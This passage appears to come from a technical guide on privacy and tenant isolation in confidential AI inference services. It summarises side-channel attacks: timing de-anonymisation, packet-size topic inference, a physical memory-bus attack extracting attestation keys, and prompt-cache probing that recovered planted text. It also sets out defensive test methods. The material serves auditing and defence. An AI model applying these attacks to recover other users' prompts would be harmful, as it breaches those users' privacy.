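Trail of Bits found 28 problems in the 2025 review, eight of them high-severity. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that those eight could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. Some of the less severe problems concerned identity. For example, if Meta gave one person a unique public key, any request using that key would reveal the sender. Meta's paper describes a defence in which another company, Fastly, distributes the keys to everyone.

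| Service | Separate for each request | Shared between users | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple's chips | Encryption, deletion after the reply | Inference software, until Apple recycles its memory | Published programs, which phones compare with a public log |
| PCC on Google Cloud | The same, plus a process that reads network data | Inference software with a short lifetime | The same, as Apple has promised |
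| Google's Private AI Compute | An encrypted session for each prompt | Front-end servers and TPUs | Published fingerprints, and more for auditors whom Google admits |
| Meta's Private Processing | Encryption, KV cache | Confidential virtual machine and engine | Logged fingerprints, and programs for eligible researchers |

### Hiding among other users

All three services try to separate a person's identity from their prompt. In Google's service, one server checks the device and another receives the prompt. To connect the two steps without revealing who is asking, they use a *blind signature*. Leaving out some padding, the device takes a token $t$, picks a random number $r$ and sends $t\,r^{e}$, where $e$ and $N$ form the first server's public key. The server signs this with its secret exponent $d$, and since $r^{ed} = r$ in this arithmetic, the result is

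$$(t\,r^{e})^{d} = t^{d}\,r \pmod N.$$

The device divides by $r$ to get $t^d$, a valid signature on a token the server has never seen. When the device later presents $t$ and $t^d$, no one can match them to the signing step.

Timing can still link a user to a prompt. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who is the only user at a certain moment. If one device signs in and one prompt arrives shortly afterwards, Google can tell whose prompt it is. Each of the four steps in making a connection narrows the possible times further. The researchers rated the overall risk as medium and the exploitability as low, but called timing the most prominent remaining privacy risk, partly because a lone insider could conceivably use it with little chance of detection.

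Google replied that the system already resists this attack because many people use it at once, which adds noise. That is reasonable for a busy service. Suppose other users sign in at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, and an observer can narrow a user's sign-in down to $w$ seconds. The average number of other candidates is $\lambda w$, and the chance that there are none is $e^{-\lambda w}$. With 20 sign-ins per second and half a second of uncertainty, there are 10 other candidates on average, and the user is alone in about one case in 22,000. With one sign-in every two seconds and the same uncertainty, the user is alone 78% of the time.

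Having many other users also hides a person less well if they behave unusually. Anderson and colleagues mention people who regularly upload large documents or always send two requests together. Over time, an observer could match these habits to sign-ins even on a busy service.

A dedicated instance could weaken this protection, depending on what it is reserved for. If each request gets a fresh instance from a common pool, just as many people sign in as before. However, the operator can see when that instance starts work, how long it runs and how much data it sends, details that are harder to separate in a shared batch. If this reduced the uncertainty in the example from half a second to a tenth of a second, the average number of other candidates would fall from 10 to two, and the user would be the only candidate 14% of the time. An instance reserved for one *user* is worse, because identifying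 one of its requests would identify them all.

Per-request isolation therefore partly conflicts with anonymity, at least when the operator is the threat. A provider could reduce the conflict by choosing the instance only after the relay has hidden the sender, starting instances before requests arrive, and padding requests and replies to standard sizes. Signing in long before sending the prompt also helps. Apple's devices fetch their one-time tokens in batches, which should make timing less informative than in a system where every prompt needs a new exchange. Nobody seems to have measured how well such measures work together with per-request instances.

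### What an eavesdropper can learn

Someone watching a user's internet connection can infer the topic of a conversation without access to the server. *Whisper Leak* (2025), by McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft, demonstrated this. Like the token-length attack that Cloudflare defended against, their attack uses the sizes of encrypted packets, but it also uses their timing. It identifies only the topic, which is much easier than reconstructing the reply.

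The researchers sent many versions of questions about the legality of money laundering to 28 language models, along with thousands of unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the packets. In a simulation with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering, a classifier could find 5% to 20% of the money laundering conversations without a false alarm for many of the models.

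The lack of false alarms matters more than the share of conversations found. If a classifier caught 10% of such conversations but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, only about 1% of its flags would be correct. An internet provider or government looking for people who discuss a forbidden subject could do a lot of harm with the more precise classifier, even if it missed most of them. The attacker must choose the topic in advance and collect examples from the same model.

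OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to the streamed data. Sending several tokens at once or inserting dummy packets also helps, but none of these measures removed the signal completely in the researchers' tests.

A trusted execution environment does not hide the size of the encrypted data that leaves it. A relay hides the user's address from the AI company but not from someone on the same Wi-Fi network, who can watch the packets on their way to the relay. Anderson and colleagues found that Google's service did not pad messages before encrypting them, so an observer could learn the length of both the request and the reply. They considered this hard to exploit by itself and recommended padding for especially sensitive uses. Dedicated hardware could even make packet timing easier to interpret, because other users would no longer cause delays.

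### Attacks on the hardware itself

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that memory encryption often fails to protect data from someone with physical access to the server, even though it is meant to. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a memory module and the motherboard and records the encrypted data passing through. It works with DDR5, the type of main memory in current servers.

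The attack exploits Intel's and AMD's deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. Suppose a program writes either 0 or 1 to a certain address at each step of a calculation with a secret key. An observer who knows what an encrypted 0 looks like at that address can read the key bit by bit without breaking the encryption. The attacker also needs administrator rights on the host, to control which addresses the program uses and when.

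On Intel machines with current updates, the researchers extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can produce a valid report for a machine that has no protection. The researchers also used forged reports to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, whose users rely on the processor's attestation as well as the GPU's. On AMD machines, they extracted secret keys from inside a confidential virtual machine.

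Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. NVIDIA likewise pointed to physical security. This leaves a gap for customers who use confidential computing to protect their data from the company that owns the building, because that company has physical access to the machines.

The private inference services have some protection beyond the chips' own. Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC. For components that could leak user data, its software attestation relies on security chips from at least two independent companies. A key stolen from a second-hand Intel server should not be enough to join the service. Meta publishes a log of authorised machines, which could serve the same purpose. It also tries to limit physical attacks by using guarded buildings and routing requests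 so that an attacker can't choose whose requests reach a tampered server.

These measures make it harder to add a fake server or target a particular person. They help less if someone tampers with a machine that is already part of the service, since its identity and software are genuine. If that machine serves many users at once, the attacker may be able to recover data from any of them.

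## Testing whether an isolation claim holds

Customers usually can't inspect a provider's servers, but some isolation failures change what customers receive. A reply may arrive too soon, a usage record may list cached tokens for text the customer never sent, or another account's words may appear in an answer. Any of these can prove a leak, but their absence is much weaker evidence of isolation, and how much weaker depends on the design of the test.

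### An audit of commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for shared prefix caches in September and October 2024. For each test they collected two sets of 250 reply times, in random order:

1. For a *miss*, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces and measured the time to first token. Two such prompts have less than one chance in $10^{25}$ of sharing their first 15 tokens, so the text could not already be in the cache.
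2. For a possible *hit*, one account sent a prompt of this kind up to 25 times. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending.

If the accounts don't share a cache, both procedures produce only misses, and the two sets of times should look alike. Gu and colleagues compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let $F(t)$ be the share of replies in a set that arrive within time $t$. The test uses the largest gap between the two sets:

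$$D = \max_t\,\bigl[F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t)\bigr].$$

For example, if 70% of the possible hits but only 30% of the misses arrive within 400 milliseconds, $D$ is at least 0.4. With 250 times in each set, the probability of a gap of at least $D$ by chance is roughly $e^{-250D^2}$. Gu and colleagues reported sharing only if this probability was below $10^{-8}$, which required $D$ to reach about 0.27. They used a lower threshold when they ran several tests.

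Such a strict threshold makes a false accusation very unlikely, but it also means the test can miss weak leaks. $D$ is the one-shot advantage, within the sample, of an observer who answers "cached" whenever a reply arrives faster than the best cut-off time. A service that gave observers an advantage of 0.1 would almost certainly have passed.

The longest tests used about 34 million prompt tokens, which cost between $1.69 and $8.44 for the chat models, so customers can afford to repeat the tests. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (2026) offers a small tool and a guide for doing so.

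Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven shared a cache among all their users: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Azure and OpenAI, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as documented.

The audit showed that one user could detect another's text, but it did not show that anyone could reconstruct it. Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts token by token but could not reliably detect one additional cached token. After they informed the providers in October 2024, at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its search model before the paper appeared.

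A test that measures only response time can miss prompt caching. DeepSeek's usage records showed that the researchers' prompts were hitting the cache, but response times for hits and misses did not differ significantly.

### What later tests found

Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, ran a similar audit in November and December 2025 on one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. The audit found no cache sharing between accounts that called these providers directly, which is an improvement on 2024 for Fireworks. Azure OpenAI now separates caches by subscription, according to the *CacheSolidarity* paper. Fahey did not retest Deep Infra, Lepton, Perplexity or Replicate, so their 2024 results are weak evidence about how they work today.

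Sharing reappeared when Fahey sent the requests through OpenRouter, a relay that forwarded every customer's requests under its own credentials. The sharing disappeared again when each customer used their own provider key.

Fahey needed both usage records and reply times to find all three cases. Groq's usage records showed cache hits in 100% of the tests between OpenRouter accounts, but its reply times did not pass the statistical threshold. Fireworks reported no cached tokens in those tests, and only its reply times revealed the sharing. OpenAI reported cached text from another account for 4.8% of requests. Fahey's main rule required hits in more than half of requests, but Fahey rightly counted this as a leak anyway. With random text, even one hit is suspicious because no other customer could have sent the same prompt.

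Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *KeyPooling* that the problem persisted on OpenRouter. Of the 28 model listings they tested, 12 let one account detect another's cached text, and those 12 accounted for 33.7% of the token volume studied. Their test uses four requests and the number of cached tokens the provider reports for each. Here $h$ stands for any number above zero.

| Request | Cache shared | No sharing seen | Test failed |
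|---|---|---|---|
| Account A sends a new random text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Account B sends the same text | $h$ | 0 | 0 |
| Account A sends it again | $h$ | $h$ | 0 |
| Account B sends an unrelated text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third request matters most when the result is negative. A zero for account B could mean that the provider separates the accounts, but it could also mean that the provider never stored the text, had already deleted it, or sent the request to another machine. If account A can't reuse its own text either, the test doesn't show whether the accounts are isolated.

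Even a valid negative result covers only the route that the requests took. A gateway may switch to another credential or provider when a request fails, and the new route may share a cache. Sun and colleagues also examined five open-source gateways and found that none gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. Doing so isn't always possible, because Anthropic allows an organisation at most 100 workspaces, and a relay with more customers can't give each one its own workspace.

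On one commercial route, the same researchers recovered eight consecutive pieces of a planted text, totaling 16 bits of information. To avoid mistaking their own earlier guesses for the victim's text, they made the same guesses against a second history that contained only the attacker's requests. They then repeated the procedure without a victim.

### Comparing two worlds

A cache audit can't detect every leak through queues, bills and error messages. Two-world testing can cover all of these, but usually only the provider can run it properly, because the tester must control the other traffic.

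The test is an experiment that compares the two worlds in Sun and Xiao's definition of noninterference. The provider runs the same workload many times on a test server. For each run, it chooses at random whether the victim sends the text that another account will later probe for or an unshared text of equal length. The tester records everything the other accounts receive, then tries to tell from these records which world each run came from.

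Each run needs fresh text, since an earlier run may have left the old text in the cache. The tester should also develop the decision rule on some of the runs and score it on the others, because a flexible rule scored on the runs used to develop it can appear to work even when the data is pure noise.

Measuring only the request that hits the cache is not enough, because the time it saves passes to other requests. Sun and Xiao found that every published defence they reviewed had been evaluated by measuring only that request. In one of their experiments, with the model Qwen3-8B, the request's own reply time gave an advantage of 0.16, while the requests queued behind it gave 0.980. When a probe hit between 256 and 4,096 cached tokens, 16 replies already in progress also produced their next six tokens 8 to 279 milliseconds sooner, which gave an advantage of at least 0.985.

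Showing that an advantage is close to zero takes many runs. With $n$ runs in each world, the 95% margin of error $w$ around the measured advantage is at most about $\sqrt{1.92/n}$, so

$$n \approx \frac{1.92}{w^2}.$$

A margin of 0.05 needs about 770 runs per world, and a margin of 0.01 needs about 19,000. Even then, the result applies only to the decision rule the tester tried, and a cleverer observer might do better. An information-flow check of the model's operations can cover every possible observer, but only for the part of the system it analyses.

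The test should cover both idle and busy servers, because an attacker can wait for a quiet period. The network path also affects the result. When Sun and Xiao put an encrypting proxy in front of the engine, their false alarm rate rose from 0.13% to between 2.5% and 2.9%, but they did not determine why.

### Planting marker texts

To test for direct leaks, a tester puts a random string, called a marker, in each prompt from one account, then searches for those markers in the replies to a second account. A marker of 32 hexadecimal digits has $2^{128}$ possible values, so a match can't plausibly be a coincidence. If the tester logs when and where each marker was sent, a match also shows which request leaked and how long its data survived.

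The markers should be meaningless, and both accounts should belong to the tester. Otherwise, a test that finds a leak would expose a real secret or another customer's text.

A model can use leaked text without quoting it, so testers using the second account should sometimes ask the model to repeat everything in its context. They should also ask questions with known answers, because an unexpectedly wrong answer may be the only visible sign of a fault like the one behind the GLM-5.3 leak.

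After a request has ended, a provider can search for markers in places customers can't reach, such as logs, disks and main memory. The KV cache holds no readable text, so engineers can instead fill its pages with a known pattern of numbers and check whether that pattern remains after the cleaning step.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that each trial has the same probability $p$ of revealing a leak, independently of the others. The probability of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest leak rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

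$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 trials without a leak, the leak rate could still be 0.1%. On a service with a million similar requests a day, that rate would mean up to 1,000 leaks a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without a leak.

Real tests often contain fewer independent trials than requests. A thousand prompts sent to one server within a minute may all run under the same conditions, and the two accounts may rarely use the same machine. If a service spreads requests evenly over 50 model instances, a marker and the request meant to find it reach the same instance only about 2% of the time. In that case, only about 60 of 3,000 trials test for leaks within an instance, and the bound on the rate of such leaks rises from 0.1% to 5%.

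More importantly, the bound applies only to the conditions tested. The GLM-5.3 fault at Cloudflare appeared only with prompts longer than 681,280 tokens, so a million trials with shorter prompts would not have revealed it. According to Cornelißen's account of Cloudflare's report, the tests before launch did not check the content of replies, so longer prompts alone would not have revealed the fault either.

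A small test would probably have found the fault if the tester had compared the answers with known correct ones. If the tester had chosen ten prompt lengths at random up to the advertised limit of 1,048,576 tokens, there would have been a 98.7% chance that at least one exceeded 681,280. The ten prompts would have cost about $7 on average at the list price.

Testers should run many of their trials under unusual conditions. Past leaks suggest testing the longest permitted prompt, a request cancelled halfway through, a full cache, and a restart under load. Changing the engine version, number format or GPU layout makes earlier results less reliable, so the provider should repeat the tests after each change.

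### What attestation, published code and audits establish

Attestation and published code identify the program a server runs, but they don't show that the program keeps tenants apart. NEAR AI publishes the code, dependencies and deployment settings of its confidential service, but doing so did not prevent the intrusion of November 2026.

The same incident shows why customers need to know which parts of a service are covered by attestation. The intruder also reached 18 AI agents on an older system outside the protected environment and took their chat histories, settings and logs. Logs had exposed two customers' API keys, which give access to their accounts.

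Audit reports cover human procedures that software attestation can't verify. In a SOC 3 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on whether a company's controls meet a set of standard criteria. EY issued one for Apple's Private Cloud Compute on 25 June 2026, covering 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. EY concluded that Apple's controls over the *provisioning system* were effective.

That system decides which servers may join the service. Apple gives a server a certificate only after it passes five checks, including checks that it arrived unchanged from the factory, and several people must take part. The audit therefore supports one assumption behind attestation, that only genuine servers receive certificates.

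EY's report does not cover whether one user's data can reach another during inference. EY expressly gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, or on the company's wider cybersecurity programme. It did not examine the three companies that provide physical security at some of the data centres. The audit period ended before Apple announced that it would use Google Cloud. The report is meant only for Apple, its enterprise customers and members of one of its security research programmes, and other readers may not rely on it.

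A buyer should read an audit report's scope and exclusions before its conclusion, because a sound audit may not cover the component the buyer is worried about.

### Questions for a provider

A buyer should ask which software version each answer applies to and how the provider tested it. A useful description of a test includes the number of trials, the conditions and whether anyone checked the content of the replies.

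| Component | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Which account or credential defines a tenant, and does it stay the same after retries and fallbacks? | A four-request test on every route |
| Prefix cache | Can we supply a separate isolation key for each of our users, and does every storage layer use it? | A two-world test that includes requests queued behind a hit |
| KV cache | What happens to a page before another tenant gets it, and what happens if a prompt doesn't fit? | Marker tests with full caches, cancelled requests and the longest prompts |
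| Engine process | How many tenants share it, how often does it restart, and how quickly do you install security fixes? | Version history and dates of updates |
| Batch | Do number scales or expert limits depend on other tenants' requests? | Identical replies when the other requests in the batch change |
| Accelerator | Can other customers run code on it, and is error correction on? | Placement rules and hardware settings |
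| Driver and host | Does a virtual machine separate us from customers who run code? | Driver and container toolkit versions, and a test of known escapes |
| Disks and logs | Where do you store prompts and cached text, and when do you delete each copy? | A search for markers after the deletion deadline |
| Network | Do packet sizes or timing reveal the length of replies? | Packet recordings with padding on and off |
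| Operator access | Which components run inside the attested environment, and which see readable text outside it? | Attestation reports, published code and the scope of any audit |
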